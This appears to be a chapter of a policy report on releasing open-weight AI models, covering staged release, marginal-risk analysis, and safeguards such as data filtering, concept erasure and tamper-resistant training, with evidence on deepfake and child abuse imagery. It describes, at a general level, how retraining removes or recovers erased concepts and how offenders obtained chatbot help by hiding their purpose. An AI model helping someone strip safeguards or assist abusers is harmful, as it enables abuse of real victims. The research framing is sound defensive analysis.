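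Researchers can avoid most of these obstacles by testing an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can suspend their account. But they can't use that model to find out how well ChatGPT's filters work. Many more people use hosted services than run models themselves, so outside researchers need access to those services even when other companies publish their weights.

### Who benefits and who pays

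Hugging Face had security staff, suitable computers and long experience with open models, but most people have none of these. Solaiman points out in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that even people with the hardware need usable tools and a model that works in their language.

If a classmate uses an open image model to make a fake nude of a woman, she is harmed whether or not she has any technical skill, and she may get nothing from the model in return. Skilled users do pass on some of their benefits. Hugging Face's customers, for example, were safer once the company knew which credentials to replace. But their gain doesn't compensate people like the woman in the fake image.

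SecureWorld reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers labelled them "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against threats from such models, and its count does not separate abusers from novelists, researchers and security teams who are tired of refusals. Still, the count shows that demand for models without safeguards extends well beyond a few specialists.

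The benefits and harms of open release often come from different models. Hugging Face needed a language model that could read attack logs, while someone making fake nudes needs an image generator. A developer can release the first without the second, so the intrusion is a good argument for open language models in security work but a weak one for open image generators. Each model has to be judged separately on how much harm its release would add to what existing tools already allow.

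Providers could also offer some of the benefits of openness without publishing weights. They could keep old versions available to researchers, let outside teams examine a model's internal workings under supervision, and adopt the safe harbour, which would make their services easier to scrutinise. They would keep their controls over misuse such as deepfakes and, as OpenMined points out, would remain answerable for their models.

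These arrangements are a poorer substitute for open release when the user wants independence from the provider. A researcher with supervised access works on the company's terms, and the company can end that access. A customer with private data still has to send it outside their own systems. A provider is also unlikely to offer a service that lets users avoid its own rules on speech.

Releasing only a model's weights also limits what researchers can investigate. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so scientists can't search it for the source of a remaining bias. Apertus's developers published their training code and documented their data, which makes such biases easier to trace. EU law partly reflects this difference, since according to OpenMined, a developer can't claim the law's open-source exemptions just by making weights downloadable.

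In July, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept its data away from Z.ai. But it could not tell from the weights alone whether Z.ai's training had left the model prone to overlook certain kinds of attack, so its staff still had reason to check the model's findings against the log.

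## How do developers decide what to publish?

A developer has to weigh the benefits of release against likely misuse before it publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards. In a staged release, the developer makes this decision in several steps. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and recorded what it learned.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

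OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive social media posts. Larger versions generally wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company wanted to study each one before publishing a better one. It gave four research groups early access under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

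Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in its final announcement that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The largest model was roughly twice the size of the one before it but scored only 0.19 points higher, which made the company more willing to publish it.

Other results were less reassuring. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to avoid mislabelling too much human writing as machine-generated.

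OpenAI monitored public forums and found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. A few people discussed using it for abuse but seemed to lack the skill to do so. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could easily miss governments and organised criminals. The monitoring also can't show that releasing the model in stages prevented misuse, since GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

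By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer stop a determined imitator, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. By November, other developers had published larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its release schedule to provide a complete test case.

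A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

### Voices and faces kept in the laboratory

Some developers publish a description of a system but don't release the system itself. Microsoft did this twice in 2024. In April it presented *VASA-1*, which animates a single photo so that the person appears to speak the words in an audio clip. The system produced up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card, fast enough for a live video call. In June it presented *VALL-E 2*, which reads any text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. By Microsoft's measures, its speech was as good as real recordings from two standard test collections.

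Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page warns that someone could use the system to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. The company has no plans to put it in a product or widen access. The page also says that any version used on strangers' voices should confirm that the speaker approves and include a detector for synthetic speech.

Microsoft ruled out releasing a demo, a product or further technical details of VASA-1 "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly". Nobody can be certain how strangers will use a tool, so this condition, read literally, would keep the system private forever. The Stack reports that Meta held back a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect, a condition that a developer can test.

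OpenAI took a middle course with Voice Engine, a model it developed in late 2022 that can imitate a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published in March 2024, announced that a few partners were testing it, including a company that makes speech devices for people with disabilities. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Before any broad release, OpenAI wanted a way to check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices users could not copy.

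OpenAI has widened access slowly since then. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices that December, though still only for eligible customers. OpenAI's current developer guide has the same limit. A customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice sample must match that recording. Any developer using OpenAI's programming interface can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm adult with a mid-range pitch", but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

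### VibeVoice, published and then withdrawn

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published a speech generator that could produce 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code. On its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, Microsoft said it had found cases where "the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but didn't describe them.

The withdrawal had little effect on people who already had the model. Users had copied the code and weights and reposted them, and some were soon preparing their own code for training it further. Microsoft had disabled the online demo, but its page, with updates up to March 2026, still linked to weights for a smaller version of the speech generator.

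Microsoft then became more selective about what it published. In December 2025 it released a faster speech model with ready-made voices, stored in an encoded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes (Microsoft, 2025). Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team. In January 2026 it published a speech-to-text model, which can't imitate anyone. Outsiders can use much of the research, but the company withholds the part that copies voices.

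### What a paper gives an imitator

A paper can save a rival team many failed experiments. The VALL-E 2 paper explains that the system turns speech into a sequence of codes and uses a language model to predict the next ones. Such models can get stuck repeating a sound, so VALL-E 2 takes recent repetitions into account when it picks the next code. It also handles codes in groups, so a sequence of 800 codes takes 200 steps if the groups have four codes each. A rival team that reads the paper learns that this design works, which problems to expect and how to solve them.

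The imitator still has to collect recordings, write the code, pay for the training and get many small details right. Microsoft made this harder by withholding the details of VASA-1, and that may have been Microsoft's reason for doing so. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) reveals even less. It gives only an outline, in which the model learns from recordings paired with transcripts and generates speech by diffusion.

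These obstacles delay imitators but don't stop them. Groups outside OpenAI replicated GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement, and a similar model was public by the time OpenAI released the largest version. In synthetic voice, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice 14 months after its VALL-E 2 paper. VALL-E 2's strength was copying a voice from a short sample and VibeVoice's was long conversations, so the dates don't prove that VibeVoice matched VALL-E 2. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the leading open-weight general-purpose models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

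A year's delay is much more valuable if people use it to prepare. Banks, for example, could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, as OpenAI urged them to do.

### The marginal-risk framework

Publishing one more model may add little harm if people can already make convincing fakes with other tools. The added harm is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. The table shows the steps and the paper's answers for altered sexual images of real people.

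| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer for altered intimate images in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already served this purpose, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images of women |
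| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove images, and the charity-run service StopNCII coordinates takedowns |
| Evidence of added risk | What open models make worse, given those risks and defences | They can depict a chosen person, non-experts can use the variants, safeguards are easy to remove, and there are documented victims |
| Ease of new defences | Whether society can adapt | Stopping the spread of base models is not feasible, but acting against abusive variants and images is |
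| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Models already published will stay in use, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms |

They concluded that open models added considerable risk of intimate image abuse. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Closed models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is still a good reason to repeat the analysis as open models improve.

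The framework also helps explain why researchers disagree. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Researchers who show that a language model could write a fraudulent email, for example, may not have checked whether spam filters would catch it. Without that check, their study identifies a danger but can't show that open models increase it.

The comparison should also include closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a restricted service is safe, since its safeguards can fail. Grok's safeguards failed, but that is a poor reason to release an image editor openly, because the editor's developer could not tighten the rules later, as xAI did with Grok.

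### Applying it to an open image editor

Suppose a company is about to publish a model that edits photos from written instructions. The threat is that someone, possibly with no technical skill, could use it to turn a picture of a classmate or colleague into a fake nude.

To assess existing risk, the developer needs to know what that person could do today. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, the main concern was model variants, each trained on a set of pictures of one person. An editor may need only one picture and no training. The added risk looks large compared with those variants, but much smaller compared with nudify services, which also work from one photo. Any estimate of the added harm therefore depends on which baseline the developer chooses.

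A useful test would run the same requests through the new editor, older open editors and hosted services, using photos of consenting adults. The testers would record how often each tool produced a realistic abusive image and how much time and skill it took. They would also have to test the new editor without its safeguards, since some users will remove them.

Even a careful test of this kind wouldn't show how many more people would become victims, which is the most important number. If everyone who misused the new editor would otherwise have used an existing service, the release might add few victims, although better pictures could still do victims more harm. If the editor attracted people who would never have paid for a nudify service, the number could rise sharply. Download counts can't distinguish these cases, and the starting level of abuse is unknown because people use these tools in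 private. Evidence on defences is just as thin, because the number of variants a hosting site deletes doesn't show how many images those deletions prevent.

These gaps affect open models generally. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with existing tools. They add that a comparison made on release day soon goes out of date, because later training can weaken a model's safeguards.

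A complete analysis still wouldn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Even if an analysis recommends that social networks and model-hosting sites help reduce intimate image abuse, the developer still needs their cooperation.

### When small additions add up

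Judging models by marginal risk has a serious weakness if every developer compares its model with the latest one available. Suppose each new image editor leads to 5 per cent more abuse than the one before. Every developer can call its own contribution minor, but after 20 releases there would be about 2.65 times as much abuse as at the start (1.05²⁰). The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk, and measure each added risk against that level.

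OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, shows how much a risk assessment depends on what the model is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the company's tests of practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well. By that comparison, publishing gpt-oss added little risk. But the best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a comparison with the tools available before such models existed would have looked much more worrying.

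*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state whether they measure marginal risk against a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some developers also have safety policies under which they may weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Two such companies could each use the other's release to justify its own.

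Comparing a new model with the latest models is useful for showing what its release will change. But a government can't use that comparison to judge whether all the releases together have become too dangerous. A developer should therefore also report a comparison that shows their combined effect, especially for image editors, where the harm was already considerable in 2024.

### How open-source deepfake developers see their responsibility

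Volunteers often make the same argument less formally. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven members of a project that makes free face-swapping software. Several believed that stopping work would achieve nothing because other programs would replace theirs. One project leader thought the software had probably been used to try to influence an election, but argued that whoever did it would otherwise have used a competitor's.

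Many also felt that their licence, the GNU General Public License, left them powerless because it lets anyone use the code for any purpose. The leader who most regretted this lack of control had helped choose the licence. Changing it later would have required agreement from many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Others compared the program to paint or Photoshop and held the user responsible.

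The members had considered adding a pornography filter or a watermark. Most saw no point, since anyone could delete it from the code, and one leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. But another member thought that even a removable barrier would stop many people who want abusive videos, because they mostly care about the result. The Grok episode gives his view some support, because the abuse grew so large when making an image took only a one-line reply.

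The project's leaders tried to discourage abuse. They published a statement against non-consensual uses and banned discussion of sexual content. Because they found consent too hard to verify, they refused technical help with any pornography and banned requests for such help. But one leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were making pornography, and ignored it because the reports helped him fix the software.

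Outside pressure seems to have influenced the project's leaders. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a log-in page, and Discord had banned some members. In response, the leaders wrote their public statement and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the log-in page. Their reputation gave them a reason to act even though they believed they could not control the software's users.

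Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by faulty software from harm caused by its use. Open code helps with faults because anyone can inspect it and find a bug or a hidden program. But inspecting the code doesn't reveal who is using the software or whom they are targeting.

The researchers chose this project because its leaders were willing to discuss ethics, so the interviews probably give a favourable picture of deepfake developers. One rival project linked to a pornography site from its own page. All eleven interviewees were men, although most deepfake victims are women.

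### From NTIA's advice to current policy

In 2024 the US government also used marginal risk to decide how to handle open weights. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study the question, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered three approaches: restricting the release of powerful models' weights, monitoring them and preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. That July, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, without restrictions on the systems then available. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that the analysis covered the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general.

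NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act where necessary, but its advice depended on a monitoring system that did not yet exist. It acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2026, his administration was reportedly considering a ban on open models, which would go against NTIA's advice.

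*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveys the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, finds no common standard for when or how to publish an advanced model openly. It proposes several levels of access, and developers could open a model further as they show that it is safe. Tse and colleagues would reserve the strictest requirements, including an outside audit and continuous monitoring, for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

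Most open developers are far from such a system. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, looking for four kinds of evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family had all four, and most had none.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against making such standards a condition of release. It argues that restrictions should be a last resort and require strong evidence, and objects that the existing standards come mainly from closed developers, who can meet them more easily because they control how people use their models. This objection is fair when applied to rules that require a developer to monitor every user, but weaker when applied to testing before release, which an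 open developer can do as well as a closed one.

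## Which safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

Users can switch off a filter packaged with a downloadable model, so a developer that wants a safeguard to keep working after release has to build it into the weights. The developer can keep certain pictures out of the training data, train the finished model to stop producing them, or try to make the model harder to retrain on them. All of these methods make abuse harder, but none reliably stops someone willing to retrain the model.

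Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make that training so much work that few people do it.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a safeguard by the time needed to defeat it. Let t₁ be the time someone needs to alter the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of pictures they must make for a 95 per cent chance of getting what they want. The model is secure against that person if t₁ + t₂ × Q is longer than anyone would spend, say 20 years. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so t₁ is zero and the provider tries to make Q very large. Someone with the weights can reduce Q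 by altering the model. A safeguard in open weights therefore has to make altering the model about as hard as training a new one, but today's methods of altering image models take less than an hour.

### Two image generators from 2022

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own computers. As Kamachee and colleagues recount, the company removed explicit images from the training data and checked prompts for sexual content and celebrities' names. It also checked the generated images, made users register, and suspended suspicious accounts.

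Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022. The release came with a licence and a filter, but the company could do little to enforce either. The model's training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained a lot of pornography and some child abuse material.

Researchers got some sexual pictures past DALL-E 2's checks, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, online communities were sharing versions trained for sexual content and simple programs for running them. Graphika, a research company, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 services selling fake intimate images in September 2023. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and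 67,000 in 2024, though these also cover offences such as using AI to write grooming guides.

The contrast suggests that OpenAI's precautions worked, but it is far from a controlled experiment. The two models differed in their training data, who ran them, and whether outsiders could build on them. Stable Diffusion was also free to anyone with a suitable computer, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Evidence of DALL-E 2 abuse would be mainly in OpenAI's own records, and the later figures cover every tool, including nudify software that was already spreading before 2022. The Grok episode shows that hosting a model would not have been enough without the other precautions.

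### Removing sexual images from the training data

Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, offers a better comparison. Its weights were again public, but the company had used an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. A model trained on few images of nude bodies should draw them badly, and users cannot restore that ability by turning off a setting.

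In a study first published in December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images tagged with three sexual terms. They found at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1 and its variants and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. The true gap is probably larger because the site stopped counting one search at 100,000. They call this an empirical success for data filtering and quote Reddit users who complained that version 2 was useless for sexual content.

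Version 2 was also much less popular for everything else, and the headline ratio does not adjust for this. The study's separate count of model variants on Civitai allows a rough correction.

| Variants on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Sexual variants for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Non-sexual variants, calculated from the rows above | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 81 |

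If people had used both versions for the same mix of purposes, version 2 would have had 81 times fewer sexual variants just because fewer people worked with it. It had 199 times fewer, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 that could be due to the filter. For tagged images, the remaining factor would be about 17 if ordinary images declined as steeply as ordinary variants, but the study doesn't report the decline in ordinary images.

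This correction may go too far, since some people avoided version 2 because of the filter. One Reddit user said the community had abandoned it for that reason. But people may have had other reasons too. Another user complained that version 2 was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles, and it had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts. The filter probably reduced sexual use by a factor of at least 2.5 and possibly much more, but these data aren't enough to establish an upper limit.

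Filtering also did not remove the ability entirely. Creţu and colleagues cite later studies that got explicit images from version 2 models. *SafeRedir* (2026) reports 23.28 per cent more detected nudity in images from version 2.1 than in those from the original model it used for comparison. Stability AI had loosened the filter for 2.1, so this result is stronger evidence against treating all of version 2 as a success than against the stricter filter in 2.0.

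### Removing children from the training data

An image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may therefore be able to produce child abuse images even if there were none in its training data. For this reason, child-safety groups advise developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

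Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9 per cent of the pictures that showed a child, but also flagged 35 per cent of those that didn't. At that rate, it would miss millions of pictures of children in a training set of billions of images.

They then trained small image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Because experiments with abuse material would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. With the models trained on filtered data, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of generating such an image. Solving 1 − (1 − r)¹² = 0.95 gives a success rate r of at least about 22 per cent for each attempt.

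Filtering made the children in the pictures look seven or eight years older than those from the unfiltered models. But after some further training, the age gap shrank to about three years, and the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

Perfectly filtering the training data wouldn't have solved the problem either. The researchers tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was finished, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses.

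The filter also affected harmless subjects. Women drawn for the word "mother" looked older, and one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its training data contained children. Standard measures of image quality barely changed, so a developer relying on them might not notice these effects. OpenAI once went further and removed all images of people from a model's training data. That model couldn't draw people at all, which is safe but rules out most of what customers want.

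Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. Their generators were much smaller than commercial ones, and their test subject, a child wearing glasses, is simpler than child sexual abuse imagery. They also studied removing only images of children. A developer could remove sexual images as well, which would leave an abuser with more to teach the model.

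Filtering training data works better for some kinds of specialised knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which a language model trained without text about biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than models given safeguards after training. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to create a durable barrier against learning a whole field of science, but not against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Nudity is probably closer to these simpler tendencies, because a model needs far fewer examples to learn what a body looks like than to learn virology.

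### Training a capability away

Developers can also train a model to suppress a concept after its main training, which takes much less computation than starting again. This is called unlearning or concept erasure. Let e₀ be the noise a diffusion model predicts it should remove at a given step when it has no prompt, and e_c the noise it predicts when the prompt names the unwanted concept. The difference, e_c − e₀, is the concept's effect on the prediction. One common method trains the model to respond to that prompt with e₀ − λ(e_c − e₀), where λ sets the strength, so the prompt now steers the image away from the concept.

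Such methods work well on an unaltered model. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) used 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate pictures. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 after safety training that penalised unsafe images. Other recent methods left 18 to 23. The paper warns that such strict suppression may also affect related, harmless subjects.

Erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to recover them. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then used four photographs to train the model to draw a particular dog. With one well-known erasure method, the success rate of prompts for guns rose from 2 to 24 per cent after the dog training. The success rate of prompts written to get round the erasure rose from 20 to 51 per cent, although the method's result improved on another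 adversarial test.

Their explanation concerns attention heads, components that control which parts of the prompt and picture influence each other. Some heads hardly change during later training. If erasure alters those heads, later training tends to bring their output back towards that of the original model, and the concept returns. Li and colleagues therefore leave the 30 most stable heads unchanged and erase the concept by altering other parts of the model. After the dog training, prompts for guns succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the same method protected no heads.

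These percentages are consistent with a test of only 50 prompts, in which case the new method's 6 per cent would be three pictures, one fewer than its closest rival produced. Its lead was much clearer on prompts written to defeat the erasure, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for that rival. Its pictures of ordinary scenes scored about as well as those from other erasure methods, so the gain didn't come from damaging the model generally. The paper reports similar benefits for nudity, but says that no method of this kind, including its own, can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately trains the model on the erased concept.

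### Making a model resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop that deliberate relearning. Before release, some methods simulate later training and adjust the weights so that the simulated training recovers as little as possible. Ideally the model would still learn harmless subjects normally, because people download open models largely to adapt them.

Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that kept an image model from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 training steps (small adjustments of the weights), while still letting it learn harmless images. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstood several hundred steps in tests by outside attackers. Either barrier would slow down a casual user, but someone with a rented graphics card can keep going, since training runs of several thousand steps are routine.

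Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading methods by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if the knowledge is gone, a model that is good at using information in its prompt can still use what the user supplies.

The only convincing way to test a safeguard on a model with public weights is to attack it as an abuser would. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this by training its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues still consider the unknown effectiveness of these techniques at preventing real-world misuse of open models a key gap in the evidence.

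### What video developers report

Open video generators have reached roughly the stage that image generators reached in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads each on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, and calculated each family's share of the sexual and non-sexual results. Alibaba's Wan 2.x models stood out in this comparison.

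| Where they searched | Wan's share of non-sexual results | Wan's share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Model variants on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Wan generated nearly all the videos on Civitai, both sexual and non-sexual, so its 94 per cent share of the sexual ones mostly reflects its general popularity. The Reddit figures are better evidence that Wan particularly appeals to people making sexual content, but Stable Video Diffusion had an even larger share of the sexual results there, 45.5 per cent. The study also uses sexual content as a stand-in for NCII, because searching for actual abuse would have been unethical and possibly illegal, so much of what it counted may not depict real people.

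Alibaba's technical report says the company scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered it, but doesn't say how strictly. The company did not answer the researchers' questions. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the ability to produce sexual content back into the model.

The researchers then read the technical reports and licences for all ten families, looking for safeguards against sexual misuse.

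| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it | How much they say |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10: Wan, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1 | Less than a paragraph each |
| Safety training, unlearning or tamper resistance | 1 of 10: Cosmos | At least a paragraph |
| Testing for sexual content | 1 of 10: CogVideoX | Less than a paragraph |
| Staged release | None | Nothing |
| A licence term on NCII | 5 of 10: Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, AnimateDiff-Lightning, HunyuanVideo, Cosmos | At least a paragraph for the first three, less for the others |

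The developers of six of the ten model families reported none of the four technical measures, and two of those six, LTX-Video and SeedVR2, also had no licence term on non-consensual intimate imagery. No developer reported testing what its model could do after further training. The researchers wrote to all the developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied. Their short reply said they had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much.

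Some developers may have taken precautions without describing them, or described them only in a language other than English. Because developers publish so little about their safeguards, the study can't link any particular one to less abuse. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers who publish capable video models without filtering the data or adding safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm that they could have reduced. The history of Stable Diffusion 1 supports the claim that such harm is foreseeable, but there is much less evidence on how much of it these measures would prevent.

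They also suggest a partial release, in which a developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own computers. Users could study and adapt the published layers but couldn't generate anything without the developer's cooperation.

### AI video of child abuse

The most serious evidence about open models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65 per cent of these in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43 per cent of the videos made without AI.

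The increase of 26,385 per cent is so large partly because the count began at 13. The count also covers only videos the analysts found, and offenders share material on encrypted networks that the charity can't see. Analysts record a video as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may be counting more fakes as camera footage as the fakes become more realistic. The true number could be considerably higher, and the share in Category A might differ too.

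The Internet Watch Foundation says that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse imagery, because they can run them without moderation. Some offender forums advise against using hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine to make such imagery, or ban members who try, because the provider could keep records that identify the user. But in January 2026 one offender posted 16 images that they said came from Grok Imagine. Analysts judged three of them illegal but could not confirm how they were made.

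The report withholds the names of the models, so readers can't use it to check whether offenders prefer models trained on unfiltered data. It does suggest that hosting a model deters people who fear arrest, even before any filter blocks a request. But the people it describes already break serious laws and work hard to stay hidden, so they are the least likely to give up because a model needs retraining.

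### If one unsafe model is already public

Some developers may ask why they should weaken their own model when people can already download Wan or Stable Diffusion 1, since an abuser needs only one model without safeguards. On this view, a careful developer ends up with a worse model and the number of victims stays the same. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

They reply that small obstacles change what many people do, even if determined users get past them. Their main evidence comes from studies of online piracy in which pirated copies stayed available but became harder to find. A 2023 review by Smith for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, found that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Another study found that people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

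Obstacles may matter even more for fake intimate images, because many people who make them are teenagers acting on impulse. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that teenagers made up more than 80 per cent of those arrested after a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024.

The piracy comparison has two weaknesses. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. The studies also measured the effect of making copies harder to find, so they are better evidence for action by search engines and hosting sites than for safeguards inside a model. Users can adapt to that action too. When Civitai banned models of real people, the models moved to Hugging Face, as Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*.

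Some obstacles to misuse are also shrinking. The Internet Watch Foundation found that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from one photo with no extra training. It also found that offenders who hid their purpose had got technical help from mainstream chatbots in setting up open models.

One person can remove a safeguard in the weights for everybody by retraining the model and uploading the result, which others can download without doing any training themselves. A teenager using a nudify app never encounters the safeguard because the app's builder has already got around it. How much the safeguard slows down ordinary users therefore depends heavily on whether hosting sites carry the retrained versions.

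Safeguards on a new open model matter least when people already have an equally good model without them. If the new model is better, safeguards can at least delay abusers from benefiting from the improvement. The data filter for Stable Diffusion 2 may have prevented little abuse at the time, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, but it did make the newer model less useful to them. Filtering the data for version 1 would probably have achieved more, because no comparable open model was available then.

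## How do model-hosting sites police what they host?

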